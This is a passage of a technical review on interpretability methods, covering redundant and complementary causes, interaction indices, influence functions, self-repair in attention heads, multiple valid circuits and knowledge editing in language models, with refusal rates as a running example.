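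The evidence for language models is thin. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed. Luo and colleagues fixed the order of the data, which makes their runs easier to compare but ties the results to that order. Their comparison of different models shows how much a ranking can depend on the model that produced it. The two OLMo2 models shared 41.5 percent of their 1,600 top-ranked examples, compared with the 2.5 percent expected by chance. But between 12 and 15 percent of the examples at the bottom of Gemma's ranking were at the top of each of the other models' rankings, so by these estimates the same answer can encourage abstention in one model and discourage it in another.

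An ablation tests a single trained network. Two seeds might produce models that refuse equally often but rely on different attention heads, and a removal effect averaged over seeds would not distinguish them. If researchers compare that average with a circuit found in a single run, the two may seem to conflict because the average describes the training procedure, while the circuit describes one model it produced. This explanation is inferred from how the methods work, since none of these studies measured removal effects and ablation effects over the same seeds. To rule it out, researchers would have to measure both effects in the same run or over the same set of runs.

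## Redundant and complementary causes, and the indices that detect them

Researchers often measure removal and ablation effects by taking away one thing at a time, which can mislead them when causes overlap or depend on one another. Suppose a model's fine-tuning data contain two groups of examples, $A$ and $B$. Let $v(S)$ be the refusal rate after training on the groups in $S$, so that $v(AB)$ is the rate with both groups and $v(\varnothing)$ the rate with neither.

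| Groups in the training data | Refusal rate if redundant | Refusal rate if complementary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only $A$ or only $B$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the groups are redundant, removing only one has no effect, because the other is enough to produce the behavior. If they are complementary, removing only one reduces the behavior by 0.8. The two single-removal effects add up to 0 in the redundant case and 1.6 in the complementary case, but removing both groups reduces the behavior by 0.9 either way.

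The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, does not distinguish redundant groups from complementary ones. It averages what a group adds over every order in which the groups could join the training data. A redundant group adds 0.9 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, while a complementary group adds 0.1 if first and 0.8 if second, so both average 0.45. This is a reasonable way to split the credit, but it doesn't help predict what deleting $A$ would do.

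An interaction index measures how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the separate effects. For a pair it is

$$J(A,B) = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

This is −0.9 for the redundant groups, +0.7 for the complementary ones, and 0 when effects simply add up.

Now suppose that either redundant group alone is enough to teach the model the same component $C$, and that $C$ produces the whole behavior. Ablating $C$ takes the refusal rate from 0.9 to 0. A researcher who removed $A$, put it back and then removed $B$ would conclude that no data mattered, while the ablation would suggest that the behavior depends entirely on $C$. All of these measurements are correct, and removing both groups together resolves the conflict. Conversely, if one group of data teaches two components that can each produce the behavior alone, the data have a removal effect of 0.9 and each component has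 an ablation effect of 0. These cases are hypothetical. Researchers have studied interactions among training examples and among components, but in different models and on different behaviors, so nobody knows how many real disagreements arise this way.

A negative index means redundancy only if the causes raise the measure. In Kim and Kim's steering experiment, edited training data and steering each lowered the share of unanswered prompts, so the positive index of $26 - 29 - 48 + 61 = 10$ points means redundancy.

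### Larger sets and what they cost to test

With more than two groups, the interaction between $A$ and $B$ can depend on which other groups are present. The Shapley interaction index averages over all the possibilities. For a set $T$ chosen from $n$ groups, which together make up $N$, it is

$$J(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus T}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-|T|)!}{(n-|T|+1)!}\;\sum_{L\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|L|}\,v(S\cup L)$$

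When $T$ is a pair, the inner sum is the earlier pairwise index, measured with the groups in $S$ also in the training data. The outer sum averages it over every background $S$, with weights that give each background size equal total weight. Suppose we add a third group, $G$, and any one of the three is enough for a refusal rate of 0.9. The pairwise index of $A$ and $B$ is −0.9 without $G$ and 0 with it, so the average is −0.45.

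An exact calculation requires $v$ for every subset. With 10 groups of training data, that means 1,024 training runs, and with 20 groups, more than a million. Restricting the search to pairs doesn't help much if the units are single examples, since a dataset of 64,000 examples has about 2 billion pairs. Testing components takes much less compute because each measurement only requires running a trained model, but even 96 attention heads have about $8 \times 10^{28}$ subsets.

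Practical methods therefore assume that most interactions are negligible. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) raised the practical limit from about 20 inputs to about 1,000. It writes $v$ as a sum of terms, one for each subset of the inputs, and recovers the few large terms from a well-chosen sample of measurements. For 100 inputs, it needs about 20,000 measurements to find interactions among up to five of them, although there are 75 million sets of exactly five.

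*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of measurements by another factor of ten. When a large set of inputs has a strong interaction, its smaller subsets usually do too, and decision trees are good at learning this kind of structure. The method therefore measures $v$ on random subsets, fits an ensemble of trees to the results, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to describe a model's output well on the two tasks where this was tested, and the terms can be converted into the Shapley interaction index. But the trees did poorly in simulations where the only large terms were interactions among five inputs, with no large terms for their smaller subsets.

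### Why summed influence scores mislead about groups

An influence function scores a group of examples by adding up its members' scores. Consider a model that predicts the mean of the training data 0, 0, 10 and 10, with the prediction as the behavior measure. The prediction is 5, and each 10 has an estimated removal effect of $5/4 = 1.25$, so the estimate for removing both is 2.5. Retraining on the two zeros gives a prediction of 0, so the true effect is 5. When examples are added, the sum is too large instead of too small. For a model trained on the two zeros, the influence function estimates that adding either 10 would raise the prediction by 5. The estimate for adding both is therefore 10, but the true increase is 5.

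Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found the same bias in real data. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and built 1,700 groups from each dataset, each containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the examples. Most groups consisted of similar examples, so that removing a group would change the model substantially. The sums ranked the groups well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 between predicted and actual effects, but they usually underestimated the size of the effects.

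The underestimate arises because the formula uses the curvature of the loss with all the examples still present. Once a group is gone, less data holds the parameters in place and they move further. In the example of the mean, the true shift is $10/2$ and the estimated shift is $10/4$. Koh and colleagues found that recomputing the curvature without the group brought the estimate close to the result of retraining. For $k$ identical copies of one example, this recalculation multiplies the influence estimate by

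$$\frac{1}{1-kh}$$

where $h$ is the share of the curvature that one copy supplies in its own direction. With two 10s among four numbers, $h$ is $1/4$, and the factor of 2 corrects the estimate exactly. The factor is largest when few of the remaining examples resemble the removed ones. Because it can differ between groups, even the ranking can fail, and on artificial data Koh and colleagues constructed groups whose predicted and recalculated effects had opposite signs. They could not fully explain why the ranking held up so well on real data, and they left neural networks to future work.

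Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added a second-order term to correct the estimated change in the parameters. For logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, this improved the correlation with retraining by more than 55 percent when half the data were removed. For a network with two hidden layers, the estimates were too small with or without the term, and neither version correlated significantly with retraining.

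### A pairwise term for influence functions

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the usual estimate of how the parameters move and refine the estimate of how the behavior measure responds. Let $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(z_i,\hat\theta)$, and let $u_S$ be the sum of $u_i$ over the examples in $S$. Removing $S$ moves the parameters by about $\delta = u_S/n$, and adding it moves them by about $-u_S/n$. An ordinary influence function then treats $B$ as a straight line. Keeping one more term of the Taylor expansion gives

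$$B(\hat\theta+\delta)-B(\hat\theta)\approx \nabla B^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_B\,\delta$$

where $H_B$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the behavior measure. Substituting the two parameter shifts gives the change in $B$ from each intervention:

$$\Delta_{\text{remove}}(S)\approx \frac1n\nabla B^\top u_S+\frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^\top H_B\,u_S$$

$$\Delta_{\text{add}}(S)\approx -\frac1n\nabla B^\top u_S+\frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^\top H_B\,u_S$$

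(The change on removal is the removal effect $R(S)$ with its sign reversed.) The first term is the ordinary sum of influences. The second expands into pairs:

$$u_S^\top H_B\,u_S=\sum_{i}\kappa_{ii}+2\sum_{i<j}\kappa_{ij},\qquad \kappa_{ij}=u_i^\top H_B\,u_j$$

Each term $\kappa_{ii}$ concerns a single example and would be present even if no examples interacted. Under this approximation, the pairwise index of examples $i$ and $j$ is exactly $\kappa_{ij}/n^2$, whether the examples are added or removed.

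If $B$ is a loss that curves upward, $\kappa_{ij}$ is positive when two examples push the model in the same direction. For examples that lower the loss, a positive value therefore means redundancy, and summed scores overstate the effect of adding both examples and understate the effect of removing them. Suppose the loss has a slope of −1 and a curvature of 1, and adding either example moves the model's only parameter by 0.4. Summed scores give a 0.8 drop in loss from adding both, but the second-order estimate is only 0.48 because the loss is already flatter when the second push comes. Removing both moves the parameter the other way, where the loss is steeper, so the loss rises by 1.12 instead of 0.8.

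This reading of the sign fails for examples that raise the loss. Removing several of them lowers the loss by less than the summed scores predict. This is consistent with the one setting where Koh and colleagues did not find consistent underestimates. For research on harmful behavior, the loss on the harmful answers is a sensible choice of $B$. The suspected examples lower that loss, so a positive term again suggests redundancy.

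For a logistic regression that sorts inputs into two classes, the pairwise term has a simple form:

$$\kappa_{ab}=e_a\,e_b\,s_{ab}$$

Here $e$ is the model's error on an example, the predicted probability of label 1 minus the correct label (0 or 1), and $s_{ab}$ measures how similar the two inputs are. If two similar inputs have the same label, their errors have the same sign and the term is positive. If their labels differ, the term is negative and the examples are complementary, because together they mark the boundary between the classes. Heo and colleagues extend this result to deep classifiers.

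They tested the estimate against retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a nine-layer image network. Each removed group was a random example and its nearest neighbors, usually 400 examples in total, so interactions should have been strong. The new estimate had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six tests, up to 0.67 higher than that of ordinary influence functions. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as ordinary influence functions. Including the older correction for parameter movement, with or without the new term, made the estimate unstable and sometimes much worse.

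The new term corrects only part of the error, though. In the example of the mean, the behavior measure is the parameter itself, so $H_B$ is zero and the new term has no effect. All of the error there comes from misestimating how far the parameter moves, a problem that remains unsolved for neural networks.

Heo and colleagues also used the estimate to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B. From a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples, they picked 5 percent for each of seven tasks, adding one example at a time and penalizing candidates that resembled earlier choices. The average score was 66.85, compared with 63.00 for random selection and 57.31 for ordinary, additive influence. Additive influence did worse than random selection on six of the seven tasks. On grade-school math, additive influence scored 19, random selection 47, and the new method 53. Simply choosing examples whose internal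 representations resembled the task's did better still, at 58. In a smaller experiment on images of digits, the additive method filled small training sets with examples from only a few classes, which suggests that redundancy hurt it.

The pairwise term adds little computation. Computing the gradients and training a preliminary model took about 31 GPU-hours, but additive influence needs those steps too. Choosing the examples took another 0.07 GPU-hours per task. But the Llama experiment tests whether the method picks useful training sets, not whether its interaction estimates predict the effect of removing a group from Llama's data.

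### Order, scale and real interactions among images

Redundancy also makes the scores of single examples hard to interpret. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, point out that influence functions split credit evenly among redundant examples, so a hundred examples that teach something essential can each rank below one that teaches something trivial but unique. TracIn tends to give credit to whichever redundant example came first in training.

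Their alternative is to simulate the whole training run. In the simplest version, each training example changes the loss on a test example according to

$$L_t=\alpha L_{t-1}+\beta$$

with its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, learned from records of earlier runs. Suppose the loss starts at 100 and two examples each have $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0$. Training on the first lowers the loss by 50, and training on the second lowers it by only 25. In tests on fine-tuning language models, this simulator's rank correlation with the true final losses was about twice that of existing methods. It has a blind spot for complementary examples, however. If neither of two examples changes the starting loss alone, the equation predicts that training on one after the other won't change it either.

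This example also shows that an interaction depends on the scale of the behavior measure. The pairwise index is $25 - 50 - 50 + 100 = 25$, which indicates redundancy. On a logarithmic scale it is zero, because each example halves the loss whether or not the other is present. A refusal rate can behave the same way, since a rate of 95 percent has little room to rise. Researchers should therefore use the same measure on the same scale when comparing interactions among data with interactions among components.

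The most direct evidence about training examples comes from Butler and colleagues, who applied ProxySPEX to 300,000 image classifiers that other researchers had trained, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 small training images. For each of 60 test images, they measured how far the correct class's score exceeded the highest score of any wrong class. The redundant sets tended to contain near-duplicates, while the complementary sets often mixed classes. In one example from *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), images of a sports car, a yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle jointly helped the model recognize an automobile.

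Heo and colleagues found much the same pattern using gradients. The pairs with the highest $\kappa$ came from the same class, and those with the lowest were similar-looking images from different classes. The agreement between two such different methods is encouraging, but the comparison is informal, and neither group tested the prediction by deleting the specific pairs it had found.

### Components that compensate for one another

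The best-known redundant components are in GPT-2-small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help write that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads, called backup name movers, make up for most of the loss. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

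Researchers call this compensation self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for every attention head in the open model Pythia-1B and found it for many heads in the later layers. It also appeared in models of other sizes and families. The repair was incomplete, so ablating a head still had a small but noticeable effect. Real components therefore often lie between fully redundant and purely additive.

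Testing one head at a time can fail to find the backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head on any score based on that head's own measurements in the intact model. Their method first ablates a chosen set $S$, here the name movers, and then ranks every other head $u$ by how much its own ablation effect has grown:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ ablated}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ intact})$$

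where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output probabilities. This ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time. The best method that used only the intact model managed 67 percent, and guessing would give 50. As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage and effect on the output. Ablating those trios first gave only 40 percent, so the result depends on which heads go missing and not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

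There is some dispute about what the compensating heads do before the ablation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two mechanisms in the same GPT-2 task. Backup heads attend more to the names once the name movers are ablated, and copy them. Negative heads normally suppress the names they attend to, and suppress them less once the name movers are ablated. Two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair.

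Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that what looks like a backup switching on is really a counterweight that was there all along. They studied four chat models that had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues turned the signal in these neurons down in steps, from full strength ($\lambda = 1$) through none ($\lambda = 0$) to the signal for the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict. A dormant backup should do nothing until the signal is weak enough and then switch on. A counterweight should respond in proportion:

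$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

with a negative slope $\gamma$. Of the 81 directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. In the GPT-2 task, seven of the ten heads that they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

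The evidence against a sudden switch is good within the range they tested. But they picked directions that visibly promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the network. A backup doesn't have to be completely dormant to rank highly on Gong and colleagues' measure, and a counterweight could also rank highly.

A pairwise index does not distinguish a backup from a counterweight. Suppose a behavior measures 1.2 with only the main component active, 0 with only a counterweight active or with neither, and 0.9 with both. The index is $0.9 - 1.2 - 0 + 0 = -0.3$, and it would also be negative for a backup. Ablating only the second component distinguishes the two cases, because the behavior rises to 1.2 if that component was a counterweight and stays the same if it was a dormant backup. The difference matters when deleting a component that seems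 spare, since deleting a counterweight would strengthen the behavior.

Heads also interact in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to study it as it answered multiple-choice questions about US history. They took three layers at a time, switched off random subsets of their 96 heads, and recorded the accuracy on 120 questions. From 5,000 of these measurements, they predicted which heads the model could do without. On the remaining 111 questions, models pruned this way were more accurate than models pruned by a method that only added up the effects of single heads. Heads acted mostly independently in the early layers, but interactions mattered more in the later layers, mainly between heads in the same layer. Summing single ablation effects is therefore probably riskier in later layers, at least for this task.

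Collecting those 5,000 measurements took about two and a half hours on one GPU. The corresponding study of training images used 300,000 trained models. This difference in compute helps explain why researchers know more about redundant components than about redundant data in language models, where even one training run takes a lot of compute.

### What a pairwise index misses

Pairwise tests can miss redundancy completely when more than two causes can substitute for one another. In the earlier example with three interchangeable groups, removing any one or any two leaves the refusal rate at 0.9. Researchers usually remove groups from the full dataset, so every pairwise index they measure is $0.9 - 0.9 - 0.9 + 0.9 = 0$, and the data again seem not to matter. The facts Yu and colleagues taught with 50 differently worded documents each are probably close to this case.

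Complementary causes raise the opposite problem. If the behavior appears only when all three groups are present, a researcher who starts with no data and adds one or two groups sees no effect. Each pair has an index of 0.9 when measured by removal from the full dataset.

Looking at triples helps, but the sign of a triple's index, unlike a pair's, doesn't distinguish redundant groups from complementary ones. With only three groups, the index of the whole set is +0.9 both when any one group is enough and when all three are necessary. Butler and colleagues had a related problem with images. They warn that their rule for finding complementary pairs is a heuristic, and for one picture of a frog it selected redundant images of birds because of strong interactions in larger sets.

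Gong and colleagues prove that ablating $S$ changes a head's effect on the output by the sum of all the interactions that link the head to $S$, so their method doesn't have to list the interactions one by one. When $S$ contains three name movers, the sum covers three pairs, three triples and one set of four. The method requires two measurements per candidate head, plus two that all candidates share. However, someone has to choose $S$ beforehand, and large interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the sum.

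The same approach could work for training data. Researchers would remove a suspected group, retrain, and then check whether removing other examples had a larger effect than before. This would take a retraining run for each candidate group, so they would first have to narrow the list using influence scores.

Those scores may fail where the redundancy is strongest. The pairwise term of Heo and colleagues describes small changes to the parameters of one trained model. If the refusal rate stays at 0.9 over a wide range of parameters, its slope and curvature are both close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no effect even from removing $A$ and $B$ together. This is an inference from the formula, and their experiments used losses, which seldom level off so completely. Even so, it is a reason to retrain without whole groups before concluding that the data didn't matter, and ideally to measure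 the component's ablation effect in each retrained model.

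## Why one behavior can have several valid circuits

To compare a data account with a circuit, researchers first have to find the circuit, and often more than one is correct. Suppose ten components each add 1 point to a model's tendency to refuse, and the model refuses whenever the total is above 5.5. Any six components are enough to produce a refusal, and switching off any six prevents one. There are 210 ways to choose six components from ten. Each choice passes the usual tests for a circuit and stops working if any component is removed, yet two of these circuits may share only two components.

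### How researchers find and judge a circuit

To search for a circuit, researchers first treat the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of neurons that alternate with attention layers), and an edge links two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. GPT-2-small has 156 of these nodes and 32,491 edges. Researchers then pick prompts that elicit the behavior and pair each one with a corrupted version that lacks the information the behavior depends on.

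To test an edge, they ablate the signal that it carries, using zeros (zero ablation), averages (mean ablation) or the value from another prompt, often the corrupted one (resampling). ACDC, a widely used search method, works backward from the output and tries each edge in turn. In the version used by Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, it drops edge $e$ from the current circuit $C$ if

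$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{C\setminus e}\right) < \tau$$

Here $p_{\text{full}}$ is the full model's probability distribution over the next word, and $p_{C\setminus e}$ is the distribution when only the edges in $C$ other than $e$ carry their normal signals. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are. The researcher sets the threshold $\tau$, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Faster methods estimate the effect of every edge from gradients, or learn which edges to keep by optimization.

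Besides sufficiency and necessity, researchers commonly measure a circuit's faithfulness, which is the average KL divergence between the circuit and the full model, and its minimality, which is the share of edges the circuit keeps. They have no agreed rule for choosing between a smaller circuit and a more faithful one.

### Choices that change the answer

The type of ablation can determine whether a component seems to matter. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, ten two-option questions about capital cities and picked 12 neurons with large effects under zero ablation. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But replacing the same neurons' values with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect.

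The reason is that these neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question, typically varying by 0.12 around values of about 2.5. Zeroing them removed a constant that the model relies on, with no sign that it removed anything specific to Paris. Both measurements are right. The model needs the signal, but the signal does not distinguish one question from another, which the random control could not show.

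The order of the search also affects which circuit it finds. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on the GPT-2 task with Mary and John and changed only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. The numbering of heads is arbitrary, so the order should make no difference. When ACDC replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and only 174 of the 608 edges found in at least one circuit appeared in all of them. With zero ablation and the same threshold, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and 302 of the 6,951 edges found in at least one circuit appeared in all of them.

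Another choice is what the circuit has to reproduce. Chen and colleagues used an optimization method to find circuits that matched the full model's whole output distribution, and the lowest overlap between any two was 34 percent. (Overlap is the share of edges in either circuit that appear in both.) When the circuits only had to get the right name, the lowest overlap was 6 percent. The threshold also affects a circuit's size. In experiments by Makou and colleagues, moving it one step up or down changed the size by a factor of two to three.

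Researchers also have to choose which edges to keep active when they test a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. In the largest model that Makou and colleagues studied, this raised one core circuit's accuracy by 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges.

### Small networks in which every circuit can be listed

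In very small networks, these differences remain even when every possible circuit is checked, so poor search methods don't explain them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran each possible circuit as a network of its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

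Each of these circuits also had many interpretations. Méloux and colleagues interpreted a neuron by assigning it a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.3 as "on", but AND if we raise the threshold to 0.7. The 85 circuits averaged about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

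Starting from the algorithm instead of the circuit did not produce a single explanation either. Méloux and colleagues wrote down two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where the internal values matched each algorithm's steps, even after interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow them to one either. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, which is some reason to hope that large models have fewer alternatives because they have a lot to learn. However, in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

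Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may not matter if each predicts the model's behavior or helps people control it. But it matters for comparisons with training data, because two circuits that predict the same outputs can contain components with different training histories.

### Language-model circuits with few edges in common

Listing every circuit in a language model is impossible, so Chen and colleagues looked for counterexamples. After finding one circuit for the Mary-and-John task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each picked the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4 percent, which is about twice the overlap expected by chance. On eight other tasks, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 percent. Twenty searches on the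 original task gave circuits of about 930 edges with an average accuracy of 99.6 percent, and 11 edges were common to all twenty.

Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits are already active in the intact model, unlike backup heads, which take over after an ablation. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the circuits exist, because running a circuit with everything else set to zero shows that it can do the task, not that the intact model relies on it.

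The results also suggest that the few edges the circuits share account for much of their accuracy. Removing the first circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy drops to about 46 percent, close to guessing. If the two circuits produced the answer independently, the second should have kept working. The 11 edges common to all twenty circuits were over 90 percent accurate on their own.

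From those 11, Chen and colleagues extracted a chain of three edges with an accuracy of 87 percent. The search found good circuits without this chain when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. When they treated both orders as one task, excluding all three edges kept the search from finding any circuit above 80 percent, which made the chain look essential. In the full model, cutting any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8 percent or more, while cutting any two dropped it to about 31 percent. The interaction index for each pair is therefore about −68 points, which means strong redundancy. This is odd for a chain, since cutting one link should break it.

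Yavuz tested alternatives inside an otherwise intact model. When asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, the models answered "Scar". Yavuz then copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, who the main character is, and the answer became "Simba". Yavuz tested 32 such cases across three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The copied activations made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of them, while copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

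Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all. In Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough to change the *Lion King* answer. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone. This was more common when the model's initial answer was less certain (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff for certainty after seeing some of the data. Copying activations from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption. Changing an answer is easier than producing it, and the experiment does not show that the intact model had several routes to "Scar".

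### Are the different circuits interchangeable?

Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether circuits with different edges do the same thing. Makou and colleagues say they do. They used a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words and a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target. They searched for circuits separately on four sets of words, from rare to common, and on a mixture. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

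In the largest model, circuits for the same set of words overlapped by 39 percent on average, and circuits for different sets by 37 percent. To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the edges shared by all five conditions and added those found in only one condition's circuit. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 points on the words the added edges came from and by 73 points on the other words, a ratio of 97 percent. The ratio was lowest in the smallest model, at 81 percent. Edges that looked specialized for rare words were therefore nearly as useful for common ones. With mean ablation, the largest model's ratio fell to 66 percent, but the shared edges barely worked under that ablation, so the figure is hard to interpret.

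Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another. Ablation confirmed that the two skills relied on different components. Edges specific to one skill's circuit did not help with the other skill.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) reached the opposite conclusion while asking whether circuits could support the documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI. Mahale ran the Mary-and-John task on GPT-2-small with 15,840 combinations of seven choices, including the search objective, type of ablation, corrupted prompts, score and size threshold. Every option came from published code. About half of the combinations (7,561) produced a circuit.

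A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short claim, such as "early layers, distributed". The claims differed for 73 percent of randomly chosen pairs of circuits. They located the behavior mostly in early layers for 48 percent of the circuits and mostly in late layers for 44 percent. Holding the score fixed, the most influential choice, lowered the disagreement rate only to 59 percent. Comparing only circuits of equal size lowered it to 27 percent, compared with 42 percent for random circuits.

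Mahale then tested whether the circuits succeeded on the same prompts, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two circuits are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is how often that would happen if their errors were unrelated. The circuits agreed on 60.3 percent of prompts. Unrelated errors would produce about 59.7 percent agreement, so kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

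| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Pythia, 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters | GPT-2-small |
| Task | Copying a repeated sequence | Choosing between two names |
| What varied | How common the words were | Seven choices in the search and scoring |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 88–96% in the four larger models | 51–95%, depending on size |
| Both right or both wrong | 78–93% in the four larger models | 60% |

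The two studies conflict partly because they use "interchangeable" differently. For Makou and colleagues, it mainly means that a circuit found on one set of words also works on another. For Mahale, it means that two circuits get the same prompts right. The agreement of 78 to 93 percent in the first study is close to what unrelated errors would produce, though it seems much higher than Mahale's. Two circuits that are each right 88 percent of the time would agree on $0.88^2 + 0.12^2 = 79$ percent of prompts by chance, and at 96 percent accuracy they would agree on 92 percent. This calculation is rough because it uses average accuracies, but it suggests that the circuits of Makou and colleagues might also have done badly on Mahale's test. Their case for a single mechanism depends on the transfer results, which Mahale did not try to reproduce.

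The circuits also differed in quality. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and at the low end accuracy was 51 percent, about chance. A circuit that performs at chance is not a valid explanation of the behavior, so its disagreement with other circuits is little evidence that valid explanations conflict. However, kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where accuracy reached 95 percent. Circuits that accurate make few errors, and those errors could easily differ if each circuit left out a different minor part of the same mechanism.

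The tasks may also matter. Copying a sequence is simple enough to have one mechanism, while Chen and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-2 may handle the two name orders in partly different ways. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160m, one of the models Makou and colleagues used, but it would not use their task. Running the transfer tests on only the accurate circuits from Mahale's grid would be a more direct test.

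### Finding where a fact is and changing it

Researchers often support a claim about where a behavior is located by editing that location and showing that the behavior changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed that this evidence can be misleading. The paper studied causal tracing, a method for finding where a model carries a fact. Given a prompt about the Space Needle's city, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, gave "Seattle" a 92 percent probability. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" cut it to 0.1 percent. Causal tracing then restores the original activations in a few layers at a time and measures how much of the lost probability returns.

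Hase and colleagues tested whether editing works best where tracing locates a fact, using 652 facts and ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one layer. At the layer ROME normally edits, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result explained only another 0.1 percent. The results changed little when the edit erased or strengthened a fact instead of replacing it.

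Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to. An edit elsewhere can override what those layers contribute. Tracing shows where information flows in the unedited model, while editing shows where a change would be effective.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness. Earlier work had picked 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads because their activations best separated true from false answers. Steering those heads made the model more truthful, while steering random heads had much less effect. But when Wang and Veitch optimized the intervention for each set of heads, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Five of 24 random heads, each tested alone, were just as effective. The chosen heads' original advantage apparently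 came from an intervention that suited them.

Other results are more favorable to localization when the goal is to remove knowledge permanently. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) confirmed that choosing where to edit by tracing effects on the output often works no better than updating the whole model. They got better results by editing the layers where the model looks a fact up, such as those where an athlete's sport first becomes readable from the activations. These edits held up better when the question became multiple choice, and the model relearned less of the old information when retrained on half of the edited facts. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that editing modules chosen by causal tests removed hazardous knowledge better than editing random sets of the same size, especially when only a few modules could change.

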